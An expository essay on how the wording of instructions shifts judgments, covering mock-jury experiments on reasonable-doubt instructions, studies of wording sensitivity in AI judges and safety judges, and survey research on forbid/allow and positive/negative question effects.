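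| Reasonable doubt, then truth | 29 of 100 (29%) | 41 of 124 (33.1%) |
| Truth only | 29 of 98 (29.6%) | not tested |

The first result would be unlikely if the truth sentences had no effect (p = 0.028). For the second, Cicchini and White report p = 0.033, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and justified it by pointing to their first experiment. A conventional two-tailed test gives about 0.066, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Combining the two experiments is fairer than passing or failing the second by itself. Together they suggest that the truth sentences raise guilty votes by about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred.

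Cicchini and White go further and claim that the truth sentences "eviscerate" the burden of proof, because the combined instruction produced practically the same conviction rate as an instruction that never mentioned reasonable doubt. But with about a hundred people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by ten percentage points in either direction, so the explanation of reasonable doubt may still have had some effect.

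After the verdict in the second experiment, the researchers asked everyone to choose the better summary of the instruction. Option A was that a juror with a reasonable doubt must not convict. Option B was that such a juror may still convict if, "in my search for the truth", the evidence shows guilt. Of the people who had read the plain instruction, 15 percent chose B, compared with 28 percent of those who had also read the truth sentences. Of the people who chose B, 54 percent had voted guilty, compared with 21 percent of those who chose A.

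Cicchini and White conclude that the truth sentences cause a mistaken belief, which causes convictions. This is reasonable but not proven. Option B repeats a phrase from the truth instruction, so people who had just read that instruction may have chosen it because it sounded familiar. People who had voted guilty despite some doubt also had a motive to choose B, because it excused their vote. Even if the belief does cause convictions, it explains less than half of the effect. The truth sentences led an extra 13 percent of people to choose B, and choosing B went with a conviction rate 33 points higher. Multiplying these gives about 4 points, out of a total difference of 10.5 points.

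Wisconsin's jury instruction committee declined to remove the sentences. Cicchini counted nineteen trial judges who had changed them in their own courtrooms. One common change keeps the instruction to search for truth but drops the one not to search for doubt. The experiments always included both sentences, so they cannot show whether this change solves the problem.

However, a later preregistered experiment in *An experimental exploration of reasonable doubt* (2023) found no such effect when it measured how much evidence people required before they would convict, which tests the threshold more directly than a verdict does. Decisions were similar among participants given Wisconsin's definition of reasonable doubt, those given West Virginia's markedly different one, and those given none. The researchers ran three more versions of the experiment to find out why, and concluded that their data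 were consistent with people having fixed ideas about reasonable doubt that instructions don't change.

Wisconsin's pattern instruction is the one with the truth sentences, so this result is hard to reconcile with the higher conviction rates that Cicchini and White found. The truth sentences may make people feel allowed to disregard a doubt they still have, without changing how much evidence they want. The answers to the question about options A and B fit this explanation. Alternatively, passages in the Wisconsin definition that favor the defendant may offset the truth sentences, or the true effect may be smaller than 12 points. Most of the rewordings that changed verdicts or thresholds gave jurors something definite, such as a number, a comparison with a lower standard, or an order about what to do with doubt. Replacing one abstract description of certainty with another may have very little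 effect.

### Colorado's "real possibility"

The latest dispute is over an instruction that Colorado adopted in 2022 and published in the 2023 edition of its model jury instructions. *Petitioner's Opening Brief* (Partridge, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the text. The instruction tells jurors that the burden "requires more than proof that something is highly probable" but not absolute certainty. It describes proof beyond a reasonable doubt as proof that leaves them "firmly convinced" of guilt. If they think there is "a real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty, the prosecution has not met its burden.

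Partridge and colleagues represent Alexis Teran Sanchez, whom a jury convicted in 2024 of driving while impaired and of two offenses related to leaving the scene of a crash. The Colorado Supreme Court agreed in September 2025 to hear the appeal. Under the legal test, an instruction is unconstitutional if there is a reasonable likelihood that jurors understood it to allow conviction on a lower standard of proof. The lawyers argue that people use "real possibility" to mean a substantial chance, so a juror with a small but reasonable doubt might convict. They also argue that the phrase suggests the defendant has to establish the possibility.

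*The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* (Lloyd and Langeberg, 2025), a study prompted by the defense lawyers, compared five instructions in a simulated trial with 896 participants. The U.S. Supreme Court had already rejected one of the five in *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990) because it equated reasonable doubt with "grave uncertainty", and the Colorado Supreme Court had rejected another in *Tibbels v. People* (2022). The conviction rates were 62.8 percent with the Colorado model instruction, 59.8 percent with the *Tibbels* instruction and 52.2 percent with the *Cage* instruction, according to *Petitioner's Consolidated Reply Brief and Opposition to Respondent's Motion to Strike* (Partridge, Kelly and colleagues, 2026).

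The lawyers infer that the model instruction lowers the burden at least as far as the two unconstitutional ones. But if the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 180 people, and the 3-point difference from *Tibbels* has a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference from *Cage* is only just larger than its margin, even before correcting for multiple comparisons among the five groups. Lloyd and Langeberg themselves are more cautious, and call the Colorado rate the highest only "descriptively". Oddly, the *Cage* wording led to the fewest convictions of the three, although the Supreme Court rejected it for setting the standard too low. Colorado's wording may be worse, or a single short case may be too little to rank these instructions reliably.

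The fairest comparison was with an instruction identical except for the "real possibility" sentence. In this comparison, Lloyd and Langeberg report a significant difference in confidence rather than in verdicts. People who read the sentence were more confident that the defendant was guilty. The threshold model doesn't predict this, since the sentence contains no evidence and should not change p. People may have adjusted their confidence to match their verdicts, or the phrase may have led them to look for signs of innocence and to count the absence of such signs against the defendant.

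More than a third of participants thought the phrase placed some burden of proof on the defense. That is a serious misreading, but the phrase may not be its only cause. Cicchini cites a study of people who had served on juries in Wyoming, where judges leave reasonable doubt undefined. Nearly a third of them believed that once the state had produced some evidence, the defendant had to persuade the jury of his innocence. The two studies asked different questions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but many jurors evidently make this mistake without hearing Colorado's wording.

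Partridge and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Horowitz and Kirkpatrick on definitions of reasonable doubt. They say that, together with the new data, it suggests that "real possibility" wording leads to convictions on less than a preponderance of the evidence. This is the weakest part of their case because conviction rates and thresholds depend heavily on the facts that mock jurors read. The two experiments used different cases and participants, so combining their results cannot isolate the effect of a phrase.

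In *People v. Simms*, a divided panel of the Colorado Court of Appeals (2026) upheld the instruction, as the court had in three earlier decisions. Judge Taubman dissented, arguing that "real possibility" lowers the burden of proof. According to Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Simms*, the majority thought the phrase properly tells jurors not to acquit on just any conceivable doubt, however improbable. Simms also complained that the new instruction left out the old "hesitate to act" language, but if Dhami and colleagues are right, that language would have made his conviction more likely.

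### Whether mock verdicts carry over to real trials

Prosecutors and courts have given many reasons to disregard these experiments. In *The Battle over the Burden of Proof*, Cicchini (2017) lists and answers twenty arguments that Wisconsin prosecutors have used to defend the truth sentences. One of the easier arguments to dismiss is that mock jurors who voted guilty might have been right. The case was fictional and had no right answer, and the experiments tested whether the added sentences changed verdicts on identical evidence.

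Colorado's prosecutors asked the state's supreme court to ignore the studies because they were not part of the trial record. Partridge and colleagues reply that this rule covers facts about a particular case, such as who did what and when, whereas the studies concern how people in general understand an instruction. That seems logically right, whatever the rules of evidence require. How ordinary jurors understand a phrase is an empirical question, and earlier judges' opinions are no better evidence on it than the answers of 896 people.

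The objection that mock jurors did not deliberate is more serious. Cicchini and White answer that most researchers think deliberation plays a minor role, because the side that starts with a majority usually wins. If so, the truth sentences could affect juries much less or much more than they affect individuals. Suppose twelve jurors are drawn at random from a population in which 16 percent would vote guilty, as in the first experiment. The chance that at least seven start out for conviction is about 0.1 percent. If 29 percent would vote guilty, the chance is still only about 3 percent. Nearly every jury would start with a majority for acquittal or an even split, with or without the truth sentences.

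By the same reasoning, the effect is larger in a closer case. If a rewording raises individual guilty votes by 12 points, from 44 to 56 percent, the chance of an initial majority for conviction rises by 32 points, from about 24 to 56 percent. Cicchini and White recognize that the danger is greatest in cases with stronger evidence than theirs. Conklin notes that Kerr reached a similar conclusion in a study of how the severity of punishment affects verdicts, where mathematical models predicted larger effects after deliberation. However, these calculations leave out discussion among jurors, which does correct a few misreadings. The lack of deliberation is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact size of the effect, but it doesn't show that juries would be immune.

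Prosecutors also say that only actual jurors can show how an instruction works. Cicchini replies that comparing real verdicts in Wisconsin with those in Vermont, where the instruction has no truth sentences, would prove little, because the states may also differ in which cases prosecutors bring, what evidence they have and whether defendants testify. Random assignment avoids this problem by making the comparison fair within the experiment, but it doesn't guarantee an effect of the same size in a courtroom. Some participants also paid little attention. In the first experiment, only about 65 percent could identify the burden of proof instruction they had received. Such inattention would normally make the effect of a wording harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the higher conviction rate.

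The shortness of the cases matters more. In the first experiment, the instruction ran to 269 words, while the testimony and closing arguments together came to fewer than 1,500. An instruction is rarely that prominent after days of evidence. But real jurors may hear the truth sentences up to five times, because the judge can give the instruction more than once and the prosecutor can repeat it in closing argument. Cicchini and White also cite research in which mock jurors reacted similarly to short and elaborate versions of a case. Still, mock jurors know that their verdict won't send a real person to prison. If MacCoun is right that thresholds depend on how harmful jurors think mistakes would be, jurors in real trials may have firmer thresholds of their own and pay less attention to the wording.

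The differences in conviction rates are large enough to matter, since an extra 12 guilty votes in every hundred could decide many close cases. Some prosecutors have called the differences insignificant. If they mean that chance could explain the results, they have a point about the second truth experiment and the Colorado verdicts, but not about the two truth experiments combined. Cicchini overstates the evidence in his reply when he subtracts the p-value from one and says that the researchers are more than 96 or 97 percent certain that the differences are real. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect, which is not the probability that the finding is wrong.

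Finally, prosecutors point out that Cicchini is a criminal defense lawyer. He calls this an ad hominem fallacy and notes that his coauthor is a psychology professor. The lawyers who prompted the Colorado study say its researchers kept final control over the design and conclusions. A stake in the answer doesn't make the data false, but it may unintentionally influence which case researchers use, which wordings they compare and which statistical test they report. Replication by researchers with no client in the dispute would answer the objection better than calling it a fallacy.

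## Telling a wording effect from noise and from a change of meaning

Jury researchers have to compare groups of people given different instructions, because someone who has already decided a case can't judge it again as if for the first time. An AI judge keeps no memory of a case from one call to the next, so researchers can give it the same case under two wordings and count how often the verdict changes. This also detects changes in opposite directions, which would cancel out in a comparison of conviction rates. But not every changed verdict is a wording effect. The AI judge might have changed its verdict even if the text had stayed the same, or the new wording might have changed the meaning of the instruction.

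*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports an experiment in which two small OpenAI models chose the better of two good answers to each of ten questions. Each model judged each question 20 times under each of two prompts, which Yagubyan describes as semantically equivalent. The majority choice differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. A change of meaning and noise could each explain some of these differences. One prompt gave step-by-step instructions that the other lacked, so the models did not have quite the same task. And if a model is evenly split between two answers, its majority over 20 trials will differ between the prompts about half the time by chance.

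### The repeat baseline

The repeat baseline is how often an evaluator agrees with itself when it gets the same text twice. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable word, but small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process a request can still change the answer.

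In Yagubyan's main experiment, which repeated each comparison 50 times, an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair of answers. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8 percent for one model and 7.9 percent for the other. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers, and one model tended to prefer whichever came first, so some of these differing verdicts may be due to order rather than noise.

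*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two AI judges compare answers to 80 prompts ten times each, with the order of the answers fixed. The average flip rate was between 2.9 and 7.6 percent, depending on the judge and the order. The judges gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 76 to 93 percent of pairs, and had flip rates of 32 to 39 percent on the rest. Noise therefore falls mainly on close cases, where a small effect of wording could also change the verdict.

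The usual correction subtracts the repeat baseline from the agreement between wordings:

wording effect = agreement across wordings − repeat baseline

If an AI judge gives the same verdict on 98 percent of cases after an exact repeat of the criteria but on only 90 percent after a rewording, the wording effect is a drop in agreement of 8 percentage points. If agreement is only 90 percent after an exact repeat too, the changed verdicts after the rewording are not evidence of a wording effect.

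However, the correction understates the effect of wording on a noisy judge. Suppose an AI judge says "yes" to a case with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Two answers under the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the same formula with q applies to the second. Answers under different wordings agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two repeat figures leaves

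wording effect = −(p − q)²

A rewording that turns a certain "yes" into a certain "no" has an effect of −1, while one that lowers the probability of "yes" from 90 to 70 percent has an effect of −0.04. An average of −0.04 could therefore come from a judge that completely reverses its answer on 4 percent of cases, or from one whose probabilities move by 20 points on every case.

### Rewording across 25 AI judges

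Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, applied this correction to 25 AI judges. Their benchmark has 880 items from four collections that people had already labeled. Each item came with two instructions that were supposed to differ only in wording. For a factual statement, for example, one instruction was "Is this statement factually correct?" and another was "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers gave each judge every item four times, twice with each instruction. They set the temperature to zero for all but one judge, which didn't support the setting.

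On all four tasks, average agreement was lower across wordings than on exact repeats. The table shows how much lower, and whether the loss clearly exceeded 0.02, the smallest loss the researchers considered important in practice.

| Task | Items | Possible answers | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Say whether a statement is correct | 250 | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
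| Choose the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | No |

When the coherence criterion was reworded, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, changed its rating of 52 of the 250 summaries. It changed its rating only once in 500 exact repeats, which are the baseline for noise. Agreement was therefore 0.998 on exact repeats and 0.792 across wordings. Noise can't explain this loss of 0.206, which has a margin of error of about 0.05.

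One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash had an agreement of 0.628 across wordings and 0.630 on exact repeats. It changed 93 ratings after the rewording, nearly twice as many as Claude Haiku, but a simple count of changes would make it look far more sensitive to wording because its ratings vary about as much when the wording stays the same. The model may still be sensitive to wording, since the margin of error allows a loss of agreement of up to 0.062. Under the squared formula, a rewording would produce a loss that size if it moved a quarter of the model's probability from one rating to another on every summary, so the noise could be hiding a considerable effect.

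Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result with a repeat baseline below 0.90, which removes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. This rule makes their largest finding look somewhat larger, since the average loss for coherence would have been 0.158 if they had kept all 98. The other averages hardly change.

They found the same masking when they ran Claude Haiku through an agent harness, software that gave it the items in batches of fifty and didn't let them set the temperature. Its repeat baseline for coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured loss from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although the model had become less consistent in every respect. So a baseline measured in one setup can't be used to correct results from another.

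### Which losses survive

The 25 AI judges are not independent pieces of evidence. Seven come from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so they may react to a phrase in the same way. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped the judges by company, which made the margins of error about 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. The loss was clearly above 0.02 on all four tasks before the grouping, but only on coherence and factuality after it. Preference fell just short once they corrected for testing four tasks, and relevance fell well short.

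The losses for preference and relevance are still statistically distinguishable from zero, but this means little. Under the squared formula, any difference in how a model responds to two wordings produces a loss, so a large enough experiment would nearly always detect one. The 0.02 threshold is more informative, although the researchers chose it after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

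Coherence has the largest loss partly because its five possible ratings allow more ways to give a different one. When the researchers merged 4 and 5 into "high" and 1 to 3 into "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point. Judgments of coherence are therefore probably not three times as sensitive to wording as judgments of fact, though anyone who uses a five-point scale should still expect a loss close to 0.181.

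The researchers withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after reviewers examined it. They had written its 75 items directly into the program but described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct candidate came first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" was indistinguishable from a perfect one. One of the factuality instructions reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that was right under both wordings counted as inconsistent. The first version also tested only three judges, all from one company, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. The results for 25 judges don't support that conclusion, and the researchers have retracted it.

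The reversed instruction changed the meaning, but the first version counted it as noise-free evidence of sensitivity to wording. In the current version, a program checks that both instructions in a pair specify the same set of answers, the same direction, and the same quality, but no independent person has judged whether the pairs mean the same thing. One preference instruction uses "better" and another uses "of higher quality", and a user in a hurry might find a blunt answer better even if a polished one is of higher quality. Some of the small loss on preference may come from differences like this. The loss on coherence is much harder to explain that way, because all five coherence instructions use the same word for the quality and define both ends of the scale identically.

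### The objection that scoring creates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier studies is an artifact of scoring. They tested seven models with twelve differently worded prompts. The models were answering benchmark questions, not judging other models' answers. Conventional scoring programs look for an exact form of answer or compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to express it differently.

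On a set of multiple-choice science questions, conventional scoring put the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 anywhere from 25 to 90 percent, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an AI judge checked whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point, so almost all of the apparent wording effect had come from the scoring program. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

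The case is weaker for individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of answers, and for 73 percent of questions, the model was right under all twelve prompts or wrong under all twelve. Correctness changed at least once for the other 27 percent, though they present the result as evidence that wording has minimal impact. The average can stay the same while some answers become right and others become wrong. But each question had twelve chances to change. If each prompt independently changed the usual result 2.6 percent of the time, about 27 percent of questions would be affected.

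In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that paraphrasing the question usually mattered little. The most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for typos and similar damage to words. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points from paraphrasing. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from noise, and they treat their estimate of wording's share as an upper limit.

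JudgeSense's main reply is that Hua and colleagues compared ways of scoring a model, whereas the new benchmark tests the scorer. Replacing a rigid program with an AI judge may remove one source of error, but it doesn't show how much the judge depends on the wording of its own instructions. This is a good answer because an AI judge that changes a rating from 4 to 3 has changed the result, while a model that writes "the second option" instead of "B" gives the same answer in different words.

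Bellibatlu and colleagues add that their strict reading of answers protects them from the objection. This is less convincing, since overly strict reading is what Hua and colleagues criticize, and JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged relevance, about 33 percent of its answers were unreadable in one set of calls and 12 percent in the other, and Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that its loss of 0.158 is not evidence about wording. But the largest loss was on coherence, where less than 1 percent of each judge's answers were unreadable, so strict reading can't explain it.

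### Certifying that two policies mean the same

An AI judge may give the same verdicts when its criteria are reworded only because it ignores the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the criteria for grading responses to health questions and left the responses unchanged. The AI judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of cases for responses from one model and 32.2 percent for those from another. Even an ideal judge might not reach 100 percent, because a response that never mentions a subject can fail both a criterion and its opposite. Still, rates this low suggest that many verdicts did not depend on the meaning of the criteria.

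Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested AI judges with both equivalent rewordings of a safety policy and deliberate changes to its meaning. The judges read the policy and a record of what an AI agent had done for a user, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The policy listed six grounds for an unsafe verdict, such as assisting with fraud or sharing the user's data without authorization.

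A language model that was not among the judges rewrote the policy for each case. Three people then compared the rewrites with the original on six points:

- how strong its commands are ("must", "should" or "may")
- which behavior it covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to justify an action
- which verdict applies when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk has to be

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people agreed that it preserved all six. About 97 percent of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed the first time, and the researchers had the model redo the rest until they passed.

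This is a much better check than the one in JudgeSense, but it still depends on the opinions of three people. One of the paper's examples begins, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The equivalent version forbids disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". Consent and authorization can differ, since a court may authorize a disclosure that the person concerned never agreed to. In the example of a moved exception, the new text makes sharing "acceptable" once the agent has verified authorization. The original only forbids unauthorized sharing and does not make authorized sharing always acceptable.

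The annotators also found no change on any of the six points in 30 percent of the rewrites intended to alter the meaning. The language model may have failed to make the change, or the annotators may have missed it.

### Equivalent policies and deliberately different ones

Weng and colleagues set three principles for a reliable AI judge. Equivalent rewordings should not change verdicts more often than exact repeats. A switch from a strict policy to a lenient one should change verdicts from unsafe to safe, by an amount that fits the change in policy. Any remaining instability should fall mainly on ambiguous cases. The researchers identified these with a benchmark that had two human labels for every case, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. They treated cases as clear when the labels agreed and as ambiguous otherwise.

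The researchers tested four small models of the kind companies use for routine judging, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its OpenAI model family. In the table, "excess flips" means the percentage of verdicts that changed under an equivalent rewording minus the percentage that changed on exact repeats.

| AI judge | Flips on exact repeats | Excess flips, all equivalent rewordings | Excess flips, exception moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
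|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Subtracting the baseline changes the ranking of judges here too. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the highest flip rates, at 7 to 9 percent of cases after each kind of rewording, but it flipped almost as often when nothing had changed. The difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

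Moving an exception from the middle of a rule to a separate section at the front caused the most excess flips in three of the four small models. In one case, an agent had republished material from a public health website in a blog post. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled this safe in all three runs with the original policy. With the exception moved to the front, it labeled the same conduct unsafe for breaking the rule on private information, although the website was public. Weng and colleagues give DeepSeek's 9.1 percent as the largest effect of any equivalent rewording, but their results also show 10.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash when the rewrite changed only grammar and clause order.

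Irrelevant additions also had an effect. When the researchers added version numbers and review notes to the policy, the four small models changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of their verdicts. These figures include noise, but noise should move about as many verdicts in each direction, and 35 of the 43 changes went from safe to unsafe. The models may have applied the policy more strictly because the notes looked official.

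The deliberately different policies had a far larger effect. The strict policy used words such as "must not" and "no exceptions" and told the judge to choose unsafe when in doubt. The lenient one used "should avoid" and told the judge to lean toward safe in borderline cases. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were responding to the policy.

But this doesn't show that they changed the right verdicts. The four small models changed between 30 and 68 percent of their verdicts even on clear cases, which people had labeled the same way under a strict and a lenient standard. The human standards may not match the two policies exactly, but a judge that applied the thresholds as people did would have changed few of these verdicts. Under the second principle, the response should be proportionate, but the researchers report only how many verdicts changed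 and in which direction, not how many should have.

Weng and colleagues conclude that AI judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Their results contradict this for the strict and lenient policies. Even in Gemini 3 Flash, the model most sensitive to rewording, these policies changed more than four times as many verdicts as equivalent rewordings did. The conclusion is better supported for small changes in meaning. In DeepSeek-V3.2, weakening "must not" to "should avoid" caused no excess flips, while moving an exception caused an excess of 9.1 percent.

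GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to passing. It had no excess flips under equivalent rewordings, and all 118 of its flips between the strict and lenient policies went in the expected direction. Its repeat disagreement of 6.3 percent meets the standard used in JudgeSense but could still hide a small effect. The result is encouraging, but one large model is not enough to show that greater capability removes the problem.

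Stability also depends on the policy, so a developer can't assume that a judge that is stable under one set of criteria will be stable under another. When the researchers repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flips rose from 1.1 to 6.1 percent, the highest rate of the four small models, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6 to 0.5 percent, the lowest.

### What the composite score measures

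Weng and colleagues combine their three measures into a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U), or 0 if the result is negative

E is the rate of excess flips under equivalent rewordings, counted as zero if negative. D is the share of flips between the strict and lenient policies that went in the expected direction. U, which the researchers call the rate of unreasonable flips, is the share of all flips that occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewordings. U ranged from 18 percent for GPT-5.4-mini to 43 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

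The score falls as U rises, even though U includes flips that would have happened without any rewording. For GPT-5.6 Sol, E is 0, D is 1 and U is 0.31, so the score is 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile". Yet the model flipped no more often under equivalent rewordings than on exact repeats, and it lost points only because of U. GPT-5.4-mini had a few more excess flips but a lower U, and scored 0.70.

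U also depends on which cases and rewrites the researchers included. Three of the five main rewrites were equivalent, and two-thirds of the cases used to calculate U for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2 were clear. If these models' flips had been spread randomly across cases and rewrites, about 40 percent would have counted as unreasonable (3/5 × 2/3). For GPT-5.4-mini, only half the cases were clear, so the figure would have been 30 percent. Part of GPT-5.4-mini's advantage over the other two models comes from this difference in the samples.

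Excess flips have little effect on the scores, even though they are weighted most heavily. E is usually a few percent and U 20 to 40 percent, so U accounts for almost 90 percent of the points lost by GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. Under the second policy, Claude Haiku had the fewest excess flips of these three models and still got the lowest score. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are their own estimate of how serious each failure is, and that nobody has checked them against real consequences. They also show that GPT-5.4-mini stays first under nearly any choice of weights, but changing the weights can't fix a measure that mixes wording effects with noise.

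The multiplier of 5 exaggerates the differences between judges. The researchers chose it so that the worst score, 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, would be close to zero, and that score counts every unreadable answer as a flip. They then report that the judges differ by more than a factor of 20. Without the multiplier, the best and worst scores would be 0.94 and 0.81.

A better measure is the rate of excess flips on clear cases alone, which Weng and colleagues also report. It is 2.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 percent for Claude Haiku, 3.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.5 percent for the readable answers of Gemini 3 Flash. All four rates are significantly above zero. If the annotators were right about equivalence, this is good evidence that wording alone changes some verdicts even on cases that should be easy. The first three models have nearly the same rate, although their composite scores are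 0.70, 0.47 and 0.28.

The score is part of a Judge Card, a standard form for reporting how an AI judge performed. The card is more useful than the score alone because it lists separate results for each kind of rewording, along with the repeat baseline, the policy, the temperature, the number of unreadable answers and the rule for reading them. It also records the model version and test date. When the researchers later reran the test with the same number of repeats, Gemini 3 Flash's excess flips had fallen from 7.6 to 3.2 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score had risen from 0.28 to 0.48. They suggest that the providers may have updated the models.

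## Positive and negative wording, and the form of the answer

Polarity is the choice between a positive form of a question ("Is this response safe?") and a negative one ("Is this response unsafe?"). An evaluator who answers "yes" to one form should answer "no" to the other. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people often don't, and recent experiments have found the same in AI judges. The survey questions were mostly too short and simple for misreading to be the main cause, though jurors do sometimes misread negatives.

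### Forbidding and not allowing

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75 percent of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54 percent of the second group would forbid them.

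Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). If so, the two verbs differ slightly in meaning, and people responded to that. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed instead that the difference in answers comes from indifferent people, who don't want a ban but don't want to endorse the activity either, so they answer "no" to both questions. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation.

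Suppose nobody would answer "yes" to both of Rugg's questions. Then

no to both = 100 − yes to "allow" − yes to "forbid" = 100 − 25 − 54 = 21 percent

Rugg's result therefore requires only that about a fifth of the public had no strong view. Each person answered only one question, so the data can't identify these people. If some people would have said "yes" to both questions, the share who would have said "no" to both must have been larger by the same amount.

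Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested whether "forbid" and "allow" bring different opinions to mind. In two experiments, one on the environment and one on ethnic groups, questions using either verb measured the same attitude, but people translated it into answers differently. The asymmetry is therefore a threshold effect, in that people need a stronger objection to say "yes" to forbidding something than to say "no" to allowing it, perhaps because supporting a ban is an extreme position they expect to have to defend.

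A drafter can easily change this threshold by accident, because two questions that look equivalent can treat undecided cases in opposite ways. A moderator who has no strong view will leave a post up if the question in a moderation guideline is "Should we remove this post?" but take it down if the question is "Should we allow this post?" In law, the burden of proof deliberately sets how undecided cases are resolved.

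The size of the asymmetry is hard to predict. In *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), Holleman also pooled the forbid/allow experiments conducted since 1940. The average effect was large and in the direction Rugg found, but effects varied enormously between experiments. Holleman's analysis suggests that the strength of people's attitudes explains part of this variation, which fits the idea that people without a firm opinion cause much of the asymmetry.

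### The tendency to agree, and its opposite

With other pairs of words, people more often err toward "yes", a tendency called acquiescence. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reviews several examples. O'Neill found in 1967 that people were more likely to agree that advertising leads to better products than to disagree that it leads to poorer ones. Falthzik and Jolson found the same pattern in 1974 for seven of twelve statements, with pairs such as "unit pricing is beneficial" and "unit pricing is not beneficial".

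Kamoen and colleagues then ran twelve experiments of their own in the Netherlands, with 1,619 people. Everyone read a text and rated it, usually on a seven-point scale. Some rated how much they agreed with a positive description, such as "personal", others rated how much they agreed with its negative counterpart, such as "impersonal", and others placed the text on a scale between the two. The texts included a leaflet about organ donation and an epilepsy charity's magazine.

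For five of the thirteen word pairs, people gave reliably more favorable ratings when the question was worded negatively. For example, they rated a text 0.59 points more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. The researchers found no reliable difference for the other eight pairs, but the average rating for each was also more favorable with negative wording. The same people rated several pairs, so the thirteen results are not independent, but they suggest that the effect extends beyond the five pairs.

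One explanation is that agreeing with a harsh word such as "impersonal" takes a stronger opinion than refusing to call a text personal, which would be the same kind of threshold as in forbid questions. But this doesn't explain why acquiescence had the stronger effect in the older studies, and the wording effect varied with the text, the audience and the survey design. Kamoen and colleagues advise against mixing positive and negative questions in one scale, because the difference between them adds error. But mixing would cancel out a general tendency to agree, so the better choice depends on which problem is larger for the words used.

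### Describing the same case in a better light

The way a case is described can also affect a judgment. A report might state that an answer meets 18 of 20 requirements or that it misses two, a difference called attribute framing. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* summarizes Levin and Gaeth's explanation that a positive description brings favorable associations to mind and a negative one brings unfavorable associations. In this explanation, unlike the threshold explanation of forbid questions, the wording changes people's opinion of the case itself.

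A meta-analysis by McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on positive and negative framing in moral judgments. In experiments that gave each person only one version, the average effect was half a standard deviation. If judgments follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of people who get the more favorable version will judge more favorably than the average person who gets the other version. The analysis found signs of publication bias, so the real effect may be smaller.

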